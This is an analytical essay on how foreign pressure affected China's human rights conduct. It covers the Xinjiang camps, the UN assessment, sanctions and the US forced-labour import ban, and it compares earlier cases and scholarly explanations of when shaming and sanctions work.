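These methods have different weaknesses, but each indicates that the camps held hundreds of thousands of people at their peak, and probably around a million. There is less evidence for later claims of 1.8 million or three million.

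Beijing changed its account as the evidence accumulated. *Kinas undertrykkelse fortsætter* (Nielsen 2026) reports that officials first said the camps did not exist, then that they were necessary, and finally, in 2019, that they had closed. In its replies to the UN and in white papers, the government described vocational centres that taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people who had committed minor offences or absorbed extremist ideas. Former detainees do describe Mandarin lessons, but they were imprisoned without trial. Operating instructions from 2017, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, told staff to double-lock the doors, prevent escapes and keep people for at least a year.

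### The UN's assessment

OHCHR took four years to publish its findings. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked for unrestricted access to China in September 2018, and three years later she reported no progress, according to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*. She said then that her office was finalising its assessment, which it did not publish until 31 August 2022, the last day of her term. ICIJ's *UN reports China may have committed 'crimes against humanity' in Xinjiang camps* reported that Beijing had urged the UN not to release it. Bachelet had meanwhile negotiated a visit to China, which took place in May 2022. A damning report would probably have ended those negotiations, so she had a reason to wait. Amnesty International called the delay inexcusable in *Long delayed UN report must spur accountability for crimes against humanity*.

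OHCHR (2022) relied mainly on the Chinese government's own laws, statistics, court decisions and white papers. Its staff also interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of the region, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities there. More than a third of the 40 had never told their stories in public, so they were unlikely to be repeating an account they had prepared for journalists. OHCHR judged many of the leaked police files highly likely to be authentic, but never used one as the only source for a finding. In March 2021 it asked the Chinese government for detailed data and got no formal response.

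OHCHR could use this method to establish a pattern of abuse but not its scale, and it did not endorse any estimate of the number detained. Two-thirds of the former detainees described torture or other ill-treatment, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. OHCHR also found an unusually sharp rise in sterilisations and the fitting of contraceptive devices. Xinjiang's official birth rate fell from 15.9 to 8.1 per thousand between 2017 and 2019. OHCHR concluded that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". The word "may" was appropriate for an office that is not a court, but it also made the finding easier for governments to ignore.

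OHCHR recommended 13 steps to Beijing, including releasing everyone held arbitrarily and telling families where their missing relatives were. After the Human Rights Council refused to debate the findings that October, any follow-up depended largely on Bachelet's successor, Volker Türk. In August 2024 he said that many problematic laws and policies remained in place. On 27 February 2026 he told the Council that he regretted China's lack of follow-up, according to i24NEWS's *L'ONU critique la Chine sur la situation des Ouïghours au Xinjiang*.

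Campaigners wanted Türk to report publicly on what his office was finding. Before that speech, 26 organisations had asked him to set out what the office was doing to examine the alleged crimes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Uyghur campaign urges UN to act on China's crimes against humanity*. In August 2026 Human Rights Watch complained that OHCHR had given no substantive public update on Xinjiang since 2022. Türk began a second term that year with China's support. In November Abdulhakim Idris, a Uyghur activist with 24 missing relatives, asked one of Türk's officials whether the office was still documenting abuses, according to IBC World News' *Uyghur activist asks UN about 24 missing family members*.

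### Sanctions, declarations and courts

Western governments had begun to act before the UN did. In July 2020 the United States froze any American assets of Chen Quanguo, Xinjiang's Party leader and a member of the Politburo, along with those of several other officials. It then sanctioned the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs farms, factories, towns and prisons. In March 2021 the EU, Britain and Canada imposed their own sanctions.

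These penalties were small because such officials rarely need to bank in the United States or travel to Europe. The EU did not sanction Chen, the most senior person responsible. It did sanction Wang Junzheng, but Beijing promoted him to Party leader of Tibet seven months later, which showed officials in Xinjiang that foreign sanctions would not harm their careers.

In January 2021 the US government declared that China was committing genocide. The lower houses of parliament in Canada, the Netherlands, Britain and France, among others, later declared the same in non-binding motions. Canada's cabinet abstained, and British ministers said that only a court could decide the question. Under the 1948 UN convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a group at least in part, and it can involve preventing births as well as killing. That intent is very hard to prove, and according to the magazine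 *Foreign Policy*, the State Department's lawyers doubted that they had enough evidence of it.

The World Uyghur Congress asked the British barrister Geoffrey Nice, who had prosecuted the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, to set up an unofficial tribunal in London. The Uyghur Tribunal heard about 70 witnesses in 2021. That December it found that China had committed crimes against humanity. It also found that China had committed genocide, but based this finding solely on the measures to prevent births. It found no evidence of mass killing. The Tribunal had no legal power, and Beijing refused to take part, so nobody presented a defence. But it published its evidence and explained why it rejected some of the charges, which the parliaments had not done.

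Official courts could do little more. China does not belong to the International Criminal Court and does not accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over genocide. In 2024 an Argentine appeal court ordered an investigation that Uyghur groups had requested. The same year, the English Court of Appeal ruled that the National Crime Agency had misread the law when it refused to investigate imports of Xinjiang cotton. Both courts were deciding only whether the authorities should investigate, and neither country could enforce a conviction against an official who stayed in China.

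### The American import ban

Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), in force since June 2022, US customs presumes that forced labour was used to make any goods that come even partly from Xinjiang or from a company on an official blacklist, the Entity List. If customs stops a suspicious shipment, the importer must either show that it contains nothing from Xinjiang or a listed company, or present "clear and convincing" evidence that nobody was forced to make it. Otherwise, the goods cannot enter.

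Congress chose this rule because inspectors cannot question workers freely in Xinjiang. Elsewhere in the campaign, critics had to prove their accusations, so Beijing benefited from controlling information. Under the UFLPA, a lack of information counts against the importer.

The official enforcement statistics are confusing, partly because U.S. Customs and Border Protection changed its counting method in 2026. It now counts individual import transactions, so one old "shipment" can become several, according to its *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update*. The figures in this table come from *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute; Miller's *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (2026); the law firm Holland & Knight (2026); and a government statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Uyghur Forced Labor Act Adds* (2026).

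| Period | Action by customs | Shipments | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 – August 2025 | Stopped | 16,755 | Nearly $3.7 billion | CSIS |
| June 2022 – December 2025 | Stopped | More than 18,000 | $3.81 billion | Miller |
| October 2024 – April 2026 | Stopped | 17,651 | $295 million | Holland & Knight |
| June 2022 – July 2026 | Refused entry | More than 24,300 | Nearly $1 billion | Tulsa Today |

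More shipments seem to have been refused than stopped, which is impossible, so the new counting method must be responsible. The value of the goods customs stopped should be easier to compare. It fell from an average of about $97 million a month until August 2025 to about $23 million a month in the last quarter of that year. Kelley Drye's *U.S. Government Announces Largest Expansion Of The UFLPA Entity List In History* (2026) attributes the long decline to a shift from expensive solar equipment to a wider range of cheaper goods, and says the number of stopped shipments has stayed fairly steady at about 900 a month.

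Enforcement weakened for part of 2025, when the Trump administration was occupied with tariffs. Customs stopped 40 per cent fewer shipments between March and July than a year earlier, according to The Capitol Forum's *Trump's U.S. Customs Border Patrol Reduced Policing Forced Labor Violations*. In July, Customs stopped only 14 shipments by the old count. The administration added no companies to the Entity List for a year and a half, then added 43 on 31 July 2026, the largest addition so far, bringing the total to 187. Beijing responded by blacklisting six American companies, according to Lawler's *China responds to expanded UFLPA Entity List* (2026).

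These sums are small compared with the more than $400 billion of goods that the United States imported from China in a typical year. The law has had most of its effect on goods that never reached a port because companies stopped buying them.

### Where the goods went

In 2022 researchers showed that a German carmaker's supply chain included a Chinese parts company that took part in state labour schemes. Despite this publicity, the carmaker acted only after a legal penalty, when the parts company was added to the Entity List in December 2023. CSIS found that the carmaker then reported itself to customs and replaced the part in cars waiting at American ports. Investors interviewed for another study likewise said that legal risk changed companies' behaviour more than reputation or ethics did.

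By contrast, an import ban does not affect Western companies selling coffee or hotel rooms inside Xinjiang. Starbucks and Western hotel chains have kept expanding there despite years of criticism. ChinaFile's *The Global Cost of Ignoring Xinjiang* (2026), by two Uyghur rights campaigners, describes this expansion as largely unchecked.

For goods, the evidence of a shift away from Xinjiang is good:

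- **Clothing.** American imports of cotton clothing from China fell, and factories in China, Vietnam and Bangladesh bought more American cotton.
- **Flooring.** Vinyl flooring often contains plastic from Xinjiang. When customs began to stop it in 2023, imports fell by 48 per cent compared with a year earlier.
- **Tomatoes.** BBC tests found Chinese tomatoes in "Italian" paste sold in Britain and the EU but in none of the Italian paste tested in the United States. The sample was small.

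It is harder to tell whether Xinjiang sold less overall. Many producers split their supply chains, sending goods made without Xinjiang inputs to America and the rest elsewhere. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 45 per cent of companies that had a shipment stopped said they had re-exported it to another country. A study by the research organisation RAND found that direct American imports from Xinjiang had dropped steeply, but many American companies were still linked to Xinjiang through their suppliers' suppliers.

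Solar power shows why market shares can mislead. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity to make polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, fell from about 41 per cent in 2021 to 24.8 per cent in 2025. If *T* is total capacity in each year, Xinjiang's own capacity shrank only if

0.248 × *T*₂₀₂₅ < 0.41 × *T*₂₀₂₁,

that is, if world capacity grew by less than about 65 per cent. It grew several times over, mainly because companies built new plants in other parts of China. Xinjiang's polysilicon industry therefore lost ground to competitors but probably did not get smaller. Its share of China's production of the cruder silicon from which polysilicon is made rose to 53 per cent.

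Some companies were badly hurt. A textile producer said it had lost its entire international market after going on the Entity List. The income of Xinjiang's state-owned plastics producer fell by 18, 28 and 19 per cent in three successive years, a total drop of more than half. But China's property market collapsed in the same years, and builders use a lot of this plastic, so the American ban was not the only cause.

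The state can also absorb losses. A study published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research estimated that American sanctions cost companies controlled by the Production and Construction Corps about $129 million in market value. The companies then received cheaper loans, lower taxes and higher subsidies. Even so, in March 2025 Ma Xingrui, then Xinjiang's Party leader, called the sanctions "one of the biggest challenges in the region's development". He may have exaggerated to get more money from Beijing, but Chinese officials usually say sanctions don't work.

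### What changed in Xinjiang

| Subject | What happened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Camps | Largely emptied by late 2019 | Real, though some detainees went on to prison |
| Prison | Around half a million people sentenced since 2017 | Worse |
| Checkpoints and travel | Fewer checkpoints; a small number of Uyghurs allowed to leave | Slightly better |
| Labour transfers | More than 3 million in 2023, up on the year before | Worse |
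| Forced-labour conventions | Two ratified in 2022 | Better on paper |
| Language and culture | Ethnic Unity Law in force since July 2026 | Existing policy made permanent |

Critics of Beijing as well as officials have provided evidence that the camps emptied. *Life after prison?* (2026), from the Xinjiang Victims Database, which collects records of individual detainees, accepts that the authorities had largely wound down the system by late 2019. It has documented more than 1,000 people who came out. But police rearrested some former camp detainees, and courts then sentenced them.

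Courts had been sending people to prison since 2017, while the camps were filling up. They rushed defendants through trials, sometimes for religious activities that had been legal years earlier. The database uses court statistics, the size of known prisons and local records to estimate that around half a million people received prison terms, averaging nearly ten years. Human Rights Watch had earlier found official figures showing 540,826 prosecutions in Xinjiang since 2017. That total includes ordinary crime, so half a million may be somewhat too high for political and religious cases alone.

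The Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders reports a higher average sentence, 15 years, for Uyghurs and Kazakhs in the cases it has collected. Its average may be higher because it collects cases of people it considers prisoners of conscience, and long sentences are more likely to attract attention. Another capacity estimate, published by the Financial Times in May 2026, is that the region's detention facilities could hold about 627,000 people, more relative to population than any other detention system.

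People will probably lose more years of freedom to the prison terms than they did to the camps. If a million detainees spent an average of 18 months in the camps, they lost 1.5 million years in total. Half a million prison terms of nearly ten years add up to almost five million years, if people serve them in full. At least 177 people have died while serving these sentences. Many others will finish ten-year terms in 2027 and 2028, so a fall in the number of prisoners then will be poor evidence that Beijing has changed its policy.

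Children also suffered lasting harm. The database estimates that in 2017 and 2018 more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang were separated from their parents, largely because the authorities had detained the parents, and some of the children went to state orphanages.

Under the labour transfer programme, officials find jobs for rural Uyghurs in factories and on farms, often far from home. They counted more than 3 million transfers in 2023, the last year for which they published a figure. The number of workers is lower, since someone who moves twice is counted twice. Some workers probably wanted the wages. But a villager who refuses a transfer risks being treated as an extremist, and researchers cannot freely ask workers whether they had a choice.

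In April 2022 China's legislature approved the International Labour Organization's two main conventions on forced labour. One forbids governments from using forced labour for political education, for economic development or as a form of ethnic or religious discrimination. Critics accuse Beijing of doing this in Xinjiang. China must now report to the organisation on how it applies both conventions, but it denies that it has any forced labour.

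The national Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, usually called the Ethnic Unity Law, took effect on 1 July 2026. Human Rights Watch says it formalised existing policies that erase minority rights, including schooling in Mandarin. Nielsen describes children in the same Uyghur family who can no longer talk to each other because they learned different languages. The World Uyghur Congress fears that the law will also help officials pursue critics abroad, according to The Tribune's *China's assimilation campaign faces growing international pushback* (2026). A future regional leader will find it harder to quietly drop policies written into national law than informal ones.

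### How much outside pressure achieved

CSIS credits foreign pressure, above all the UFLPA, with helping to reduce the number of people in detention by hundreds of thousands. The dates do not support this for the camps, which had largely emptied by the end of 2019, several months before the first American sanctions on Xinjiang's leaders and two and a half years before the UFLPA took effect.

If foreign pressure helped to close the camps, it must have been the earlier pressure, which mostly consisted of exposing them. By late 2019 the UN committee had expressed alarm, 22 governments had signed a critical letter, Washington had restricted exports to some of Xinjiang's police agencies, and newspapers had published leaked documents. On 3 December the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for sanctions. Six days later Xinjiang's governor, Shohrat Zakir, announced that all the "trainees"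 had graduated. The camps had already been releasing people for months, although the timing of the announcement makes it look like a response to Washington.

Beijing also had its own reasons to close the camps, which were expensive and took workers away from farms and factories. Xinjiang's leaders had planned in 2017 to return the region to "basic normality" within three years and achieve complete stability within five, and they may simply have kept to that timetable. Foreign exposure could still have made the camps harder to keep, since the government had trouble explaining why it was holding people without trial. A prison sentence is easier to defend as an ordinary matter of domestic law, even after a sham trial.

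The clearest success for outside pressure involved ethnic Kazakhs. Their relatives in Kazakhstan recorded hundreds of video appeals, and Kazakhstan's government, which is friendly to Beijing, quietly took up their case. In January 2019 it announced that China would let more than 2,000 ethnic Kazakhs leave. This was a tactical concession to a neighbour whose support Beijing wanted to keep, and most Uyghurs had no such government to speak for them.

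Outside pressure also deserves much of the credit for the labour conventions. China had promised the EU in their investment agreement of December 2020 that it would work towards ratifying them, and the legislature approved them a month before Bachelet's visit. The UFLPA, which was about to take effect, may have been another reason. The EU obtained this change in Chinese law while offering something Beijing wanted, but the change has had no visible effect on labour transfers.

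### Can import bans do what condemnation could not?

Supporters of import bans argue that condemnation works only if Beijing cares about it, whereas a ban works through importers, who have to comply. A carmaker can replace a supplier within weeks, without Beijing's agreement. The ban also avoids the problem that ruined Clinton's threat over trade status, because it is already in force and customs officers apply it every day. Uyghur organisations abroad overwhelmingly support it. They want forced labour to cost the Chinese government more than it is worth, and even if that never happens, Americans will at least have stopped paying for it.

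CSIS adds that nobody judges a law against murder by whether murders have stopped. This is a fair defence of the UFLPA as a trade law, and by that standard it has done more than any UN statement. The comparison is less helpful to campaigners who hoped to change conditions in Xinjiang, because American customs can only block imports and cannot arrest those responsible, as police can with a murderer. Labour transfers increased in the law's first full year. CSIS acknowledges a risk that the pressure encouraged Beijing to expand the programme, though officials had already been expanding it.

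The law also gives Beijing little reason to make partial improvements. It expires in December 2029, or earlier if the president determines that China has ended mass internment, forced labour and other gross abuses in Xinjiang. If Beijing abolished half of its labour transfers, it would get no relief. A company, however, can get off the Entity List by changing its own practices, which may be one reason companies have responded to the law and the government has not.

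Uzbekistan is the most encouraging precedent. For decades its government forced people, including children, to pick cotton. Hundreds of foreign brands boycotted the crop, international inspectors monitored the harvest, and forced picking had largely ended by 2021. But the decisive reforms began only after the country's long-serving president died in 2016 and his successor sought foreign investment. Uzbekistan also depended far more on cotton than China does, and its leaders did not regard forced cotton picking as essential to keeping the country united.

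America's import ban would put more pressure on Beijing if the refused goods could not be sold elsewhere. Canada and Mexico also have bans, and from December 2027 an EU regulation will forbid the sale of any product made with forced labour. The regulation does not presume that goods from Xinjiang were made that way, so European officials will have to investigate each case and establish that workers were forced, although they may draw conclusions when a company or government refuses to cooperate. In August 2026 Human Rights Watch was still urging the EU to name Xinjiang in its planned database of high-risk areas. Listing it would at least help investigators and importers decide where to look first.

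## When pressure on China worked, and rival explanations of why it mostly failed

In 2019 Kazakhstan got Beijing to let more than 2,000 people leave China, and it did so without imposing sanctions or condemning anyone in public. Several earlier cases are also evidence that pressure has not failed completely. Between 1997 and 2008 Beijing freed well-known dissidents, signed the two main UN human rights covenants, reformed its death penalty and changed its policy on Darfur, in western Sudan. Foreigners had asked for each step, but the evidence that Beijing acted because they asked is much stronger in some cases than in others.

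### Prisoners and covenants

After 1994 Washington no longer threatened China's trade status, but it could still grant or refuse summits and propose resolutions at the UN Commission on Human Rights. Chinese leaders wanted the summits and wanted to avoid the resolutions.

| Date | Beijing's step | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1997 | Signs the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights | President Jiang Zemin is starting a state visit to the United States |
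| 16 November 1997 | Frees Wei Jingsheng | Jiang has been home for two weeks |
| 12 March 1998 | Promises to sign the covenant on civil and political rights | The UN Commission is about to open its yearly session |
| 19 April 1998 | Frees Wang Dan, a student leader from 1989 | President Clinton is due in Beijing in June |
| 5 October 1998 | Signs the covenant on civil and political rights | Tony Blair, the British prime minister, arrives the next day |
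| 28 February 2001 | Ratifies the economic covenant | Olympic inspectors have just left Beijing, which is bidding for the 2008 Games |

The dates alone prove little, because summits and UN meetings are so frequent that almost any day falls near one. The exchange in March 1998 is better evidence. The day after Beijing promised to sign the second covenant, Washington announced that it would not propose a resolution on China that year.

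Beijing gave up less than it seemed to. Wei and Wang got out on "medical parole" with years of their sentences left, but both flew straight to the United States, so the releases also removed two critics from China. In December 1998, less than three months after China signed the covenant on civil and political rights, courts sentenced Xu Wenli and two other organisers of the new China Democracy Party to between 11 and 13 years in prison.

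China ratified the economic covenant with a reservation that it would apply the right to form and join the trade union of one's choice only as Chinese law allowed, and Chinese law allows only a single official federation. Ratification did at least mean that a UN committee now reviews China's compliance every few years. China still has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, 28 years after signing it.

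Beijing continued to trade prisoners for diplomatic benefits, though less often. In March 2005 it released the Uyghur businesswoman Rebiya Kadeer days before the US secretary of state visited, and Washington again decided against a resolution. In July 2018 it let Liu Xia, the widow of Liu Xiaobo, fly to Germany the day after Premier Li Keqiang met Chancellor Angela Merkel in Berlin.

### The review of death sentences

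On 1 January 2007 China's Supreme People's Court took back the power to review every sentence of immediate execution. The central government had given local courts more freedom to impose death sentences during its "strike hard" campaigns against crime in the 1980s and 1990s, and those courts had executed innocent people. Supreme People's Court officials said the court rejected about 15 per cent of the sentences it reviewed in 2007. The number of executions is a state secret, but Dui Hua's estimates fell from about 7,000 in 2006 to about 2,400 in 2013.

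China's reduction in executions may be the largest improvement in the record, measured in lives, but foreign pressure probably had little to do with it. *Advocacy under Authoritarianism* (Noakes 2011) studies the campaign by Amnesty International and other groups to abolish capital punishment in China. Chinese leaders refused to abolish it and adopted a policy of "kill fewer, kill carefully", which let them appear both tough on crime and more law-abiding. Surveys found broad support for the death penalty, even among students.

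Wrongful convictions had also embarrassed Chinese courts. In 2005 a woman came home alive after her husband, She Xianglin, had spent 11 years in prison for murdering her. The same year, a man confessed to a murder for which Nie Shubin had been executed in 1995. These scandals gave the leadership a strong domestic reason to supervise local courts.

Foreign governments had some influence over individual cases. European and Canadian courts are reluctant to hand over suspects who may face execution, and China wanted fugitives back, so in a 2005 extradition treaty it accepted that Spain could refuse to send people who might be put to death. But this does not explain why China's Supreme People's Court began to review the death sentences of people who had never left the country.

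### Darfur before the Olympics

From 2003, Sudan's government and its militias killed or drove out huge numbers of civilians in Darfur. China bought most of Sudan's oil and sold it weapons. When the UN Security Council approved a peacekeeping force in August 2006, China abstained, and Sudan refused to let the force in.

In March 2007 the actress Mia Farrow and her son Ronan published an article in the Wall Street Journal about the coming "Genocide Olympics". They named the film director Steven Spielberg, who was advising Beijing on the opening ceremony. Within days Spielberg wrote to President Hu Jintao. In April a senior Chinese diplomat toured refugee camps in Darfur, and in May Beijing appointed a special envoy. Sudan accepted a joint UN and African Union force in June. In July China voted to send up to 26,000 soldiers and police, and that autumn it contributed military engineers.

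The speed of these steps suggests that the campaign mattered, but Beijing had begun to change its policy before the campaign started. Chinese diplomats helped get Sudan to agree in principle to a joint force in November 2006, and Hu raised Darfur with Sudan's president in Khartoum in February 2007. African governments, which China was courting, also wanted the force. The Olympic campaign therefore probably made Beijing act faster and more publicly on a policy it was already considering.

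The change was also limited. China and other members got the threat of sanctions removed from the July resolution, and China kept buying Sudanese oil. Spielberg resigned in February 2008, saying Beijing had not done enough. When the Games opened that August, fewer than half the peacekeepers had arrived.

### Roth's case that Beijing is vulnerable

Kenneth Roth, who ran Human Rights Watch from 1993 to 2022, thinks campaigners have more influence over Beijing than its defiance suggests. He explains why in ChinaFile's *China’s Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices*, an excerpt from his memoir. The Communist Party claims that Chinese people don't need elections because they are content with its rule. It cannot prove this, because it imprisons people who disagree in public. People in Hong Kong could still speak freely in 2019, and when hundreds of thousands of them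 marched for democracy that year, Beijing took away their freedom.

Roth thinks the Party looks abroad for the approval it cannot demonstrate at home. If other governments treat it as legitimate, it can suggest to Chinese citizens that they should too. Condemnation at the UN undermines that message, so Beijing works hard to prevent it. Before the Human Rights Council voted on Xinjiang in 2022, Xi Jinping reportedly called several heads of state himself. Roth also thinks Beijing was responding to pressure when it changed its account of the camps and let some Uyghurs travel.

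He therefore argues that campaigners should keep up the pressure until repression hurts Beijing more than it helps. He expects this to become easier as China's economy slows. Until then, he wants them to look for signs that the government feels the pressure, not only for immediate changes in its behavior.

Those signs are good evidence that Beijing dislikes condemnation, but not that it is willing to change. Beijing has a reason to block condemnation through lobbying and favours if doing so is less of a burden than being condemned. It has a reason to comply only if meeting the demand would be less of a burden than either. Xi's telephone calls suggest that Beijing found lobbying less of a burden than condemnation, but they are not evidence of how it viewed compliance. If closing the prisons in Xinjiang seems far more dangerous to Chinese leaders than a few months of lobbying, they will keep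 lobbying.

Roth's practical advice addresses this problem. When many governments criticise China together, Beijing cannot easily punish them all, so *B* rises. But even if blocking became impossible, Beijing could still put up with the condemnation. American criticism also sometimes makes Chinese people more satisfied with their government. Roth's theory is more convincing about audiences that Beijing cannot dismiss as hostile.

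### The nuclear test ban

Such an audience helped bring China into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions. Alastair Iain Johnston studied China's conduct in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000 in *Social States* (2008). He asked whether governments ever cooperate when it does not serve their material power, and he looked for three processes. Officials may copy others because they are new to an institution. They may be persuaded that a policy is right. Or they may give way to social influence without changing their minds, because they want approval and fear isolation.

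Johnston regarded the test ban as a case of social influence. China had carried out about 45 tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and was still developing smaller warheads, so a ban would preserve an American advantage. But most developing countries wanted the treaty, and China claimed to be on their side. Chinese arms control specialists told Johnston that the country's image would suffer if it obstructed the treaty. He concluded that this concern helped persuade Beijing to sign, and that material rewards and threats could not explain the decision.

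Other accounts of the talks partly support this. Chinese negotiators had called for a ban on explosions of any size, probably without expecting the Americans to agree. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported at the time that when Washington accepted this "zero yield" standard in 1995, Beijing could not publicly refuse it. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic account from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, explains that China suspended its tests partly to show that it would sign on time and follow "the world trend".

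But China did not let concern for its image interfere with its testing programme, and it kept testing once or twice a year during the talks (Johnson, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, 2013). The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) lists France and China among the governments that prevented an early agreement in 1995, which developing countries wanted. Poole (1996) reported from Beijing that China set off a last explosion on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium the same day. China signed the treaty on 24 September.

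Beijing also had material reasons to sign. Japan froze its grant aid in 1995 to protest the tests. A Chinese negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had put great pressure on China. An opinion piece in The Japan Times, *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), cites a press report that Washington had offered technology for simulating tests on computers. The writer suspected that a technical breakthrough had made further tests unnecessary.

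These explanations can be combined. The date of the last test suggests that Chinese scientists had finished the work they most needed, and Johnston's explanation accounts for why Beijing then gave up the right to test again. Japan's grants were too small to persuade Beijing to give up that right, and nobody has shown that China received the simulation technology.

China has also given up less under the treaty than Johnston's account might suggest. The treaty takes effect only when 44 listed countries have ratified it, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. RNA Media's *1996 Moratorium* (2025) notes that China has signed but not ratified it. The United States has not ratified it either. Still, China has announced no test since 1996, although American officials have questioned some activity at its test site. Eric Arnett, of the research institute SIPRI, called China's acceptance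 of the treaty a watershed in its arms control policy.

### Six campaigns compared

Noakes turned his doctoral research into a book, *The Advocacy Trap* (2017), which compares six international campaigns in China.

| Campaign | Original aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | Better protection for patents, trademarks and copyright | New laws, but weak enforcement |
| HIV/AIDS | Better treatment and care | Largely achieved |
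| Death penalty | Abolition | Fewer executions, mainly for domestic reasons |
| Climate change | A firm cap on emissions, with tradable permits | Campaigners settled for other targets |
| Tibet | Independence | Nothing; the Dalai Lama now asks for autonomy |
| Falun Gong | Justice for a banned spiritual movement | Nothing |

Noakes found that success depended most consistently on whether a campaign's aim fitted the government's priorities. He thinks those priorities come largely from the Party's need to keep public consent, so its leaders weigh the risk of acting against the risk of doing nothing. Ignoring Falun Gong carries little risk for them at home, whereas failing to control an epidemic could carry a great deal.

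The HIV/AIDS campaign shows how foreigners can use such a calculation. Noakes told Maria Armoudian in an interview that Chinese leaders at first treated AIDS as a disease of decadent capitalist societies. Once the epidemic threatened the Party's reputation for competence, UN scientists and other experts offered data and practical advice in neutral language. They recognised an opening they had not created and helped decide what the government did next.

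Campaigns can also change to suit Beijing, which Noakes calls "advocacy drift". Greenpeace and its allies wanted a cap on China's emissions and a market in permits. When the government refused, they worked with state agencies on other ways to reduce emissions. This may have been a sensible compromise. Beijing started a national carbon market in 2021, though without the firm overall cap the campaigners wanted.

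Explaining a campaign's success by its fit with state aims is circular if the only evidence that Beijing favoured a policy is that it adopted the policy. The explanation then can't predict which campaigns will succeed. It is also hard to separate fit from pressure. The intellectual property campaign suited a government that wanted foreign investment, but it also had unusually strong foreign backing, including American threats of sanctions and the conditions for joining the World Trade Organization. Either explanation would predict new laws. Enforcement was a better test of what officials wanted, and it stayed weak. In 2011, for example, reporters found a fake Apple shop in Kunming.

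In his review of the book, Anthony Spires (2019) did not find it very surprising that the state matters in China. He valued the case studies more, and wished that Noakes had considered other authoritarian countries and the crackdown on civil society under Xi. The book is based on about 18 interviews from 2009 to 2013, when foreign organisations could still work more freely.

### What happens in other countries

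OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* summarises a much broader test by the political scientists Amanda Murdie and David Davis. They used Reuters reports to record when human rights organisations publicly criticised governments, and compared this with how roughly 130 states treated their citizens between 1992 and 2004. Criticism from these organisations alone brought no improvement. Abuses such as torture and political imprisonment did decline when the organisations had many local counterparts, or when foreign governments and international bodies joined in. This outside support mattered more, and could help even where no domestic groups existed.

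Murdie later reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *The path of the boomerang* (2020), Michelle Allendoerfer, Murdie and Ryan Welch separated the effect of criticism into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through sanctions and military interventions

The boomerang pattern implies that the sanctions and interventions that follow criticism should improve human rights, but their estimated effect was negative. Criticism still helped overall, though they cancelled some of its benefit. For example, if criticism directly raised a country's score by 10 points and indirectly lowered it by 3, the total improvement would be 7.

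The first study measures outside pressure as public criticism and demands, and the second as economic penalties and armed force. Governments may respond to criticism from many sides but become more repressive when they feel under attack. The second study may also make sanctions look worse than they are, because governments tend to impose them where abuses are already getting worse, and statistical controls may not fully remove this bias.

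The identity of the critic also matters. Rochelle Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), argues that governments take criticism from friends more seriously than criticism from rivals. A friend has something to withhold and no obvious wish to do harm, while a leader who defies a rival can win support at home. But governments have more to lose by criticising a friend, so they mostly criticise rivals, on whom shaming works least. Aloisi's (2024) review of the book, also titled *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, cites Beijing's counter-accusations against Washington over Xinjiang as an example.

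According to *The shamer's dilemma* (Conley Tyler 2026), much of Terman's evidence comes from the Human Rights Council's review of every UN member. In it, governments make recommendations to each other, and the government under review states which ones it accepts. This allows a fair comparison of critics, but it measures what governments promise rather than whether they act. A government may accept a friend's recommendation out of politeness and then ignore it.

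Terman's finding also doesn't mean that rivals and outsiders should always keep quiet. Keen largely agrees with her in another review, *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2025), but describes how Western reluctance to criticise Sudan made its famine of the late 1980s worse. Public exposure later helped to end the famine, but it also pushed Sudan away from the West.

### Five explanations of failure

Each common explanation of why pressure on China mostly failed makes a prediction about where it should have worked.

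| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Such campaigns seldom work anywhere | China gives way about as rarely as similar governments facing similar demands |
| China is too powerful | Beijing made important concessions when it was weak and makes almost none now |
| The senders were inconsistent | Steady pressure succeeds where wavering pressure failed |
| There was no domestic partner | Campaigns with partners in China succeed and those without them fail |
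| The demands threatened Party rule | In the same years, Beijing gives way on some subjects and refuses on others |

**Such campaigns usually fail in other countries too.** *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer et al., 2007) judged about a third of 204 uses of sanctions at least partly successful. The share rose to about half for modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner. China's record of freed prisoners and little else is therefore not very unusual. The Soviet Union behaved similarly, letting about 51,000 Jews emigrate in 1979, when it wanted trade and an arms treaty with the United States, and fewer than 1,000 in 1984, when relations were bad. This similarity is a reason to doubt explanations that depend on something unique to China. But a low average success rate cannot explain why Beijing changed its policy on Darfur and not on Tibet.

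**China's power** does not fully explain why pressure mostly failed. In 1990, when its economy was about 6 per cent the size of America's, China refused to loosen its political controls. It gave way on Darfur in 2007, when the figure was about a quarter, and ratified two conventions on forced labour in 2022, when it was about 70 per cent. Much weaker governments have also held out. Noakes mentions Cuba, which survived more than fifty years of American embargo.

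China's growing power does help explain why small concessions became rarer and harder to win. In 1997 Beijing let Wei Jingsheng go abroad, but in 2017 it ignored German and American appeals to let the dying Liu Xiaobo do the same. China's wealth also lets it retaliate against critics, which keeps many of them quiet. But Beijing protected the Party's monopoly on power just as firmly when China was poor, so wealth and power mainly affect how much outside pressure it faces and how many prisoners it will trade.

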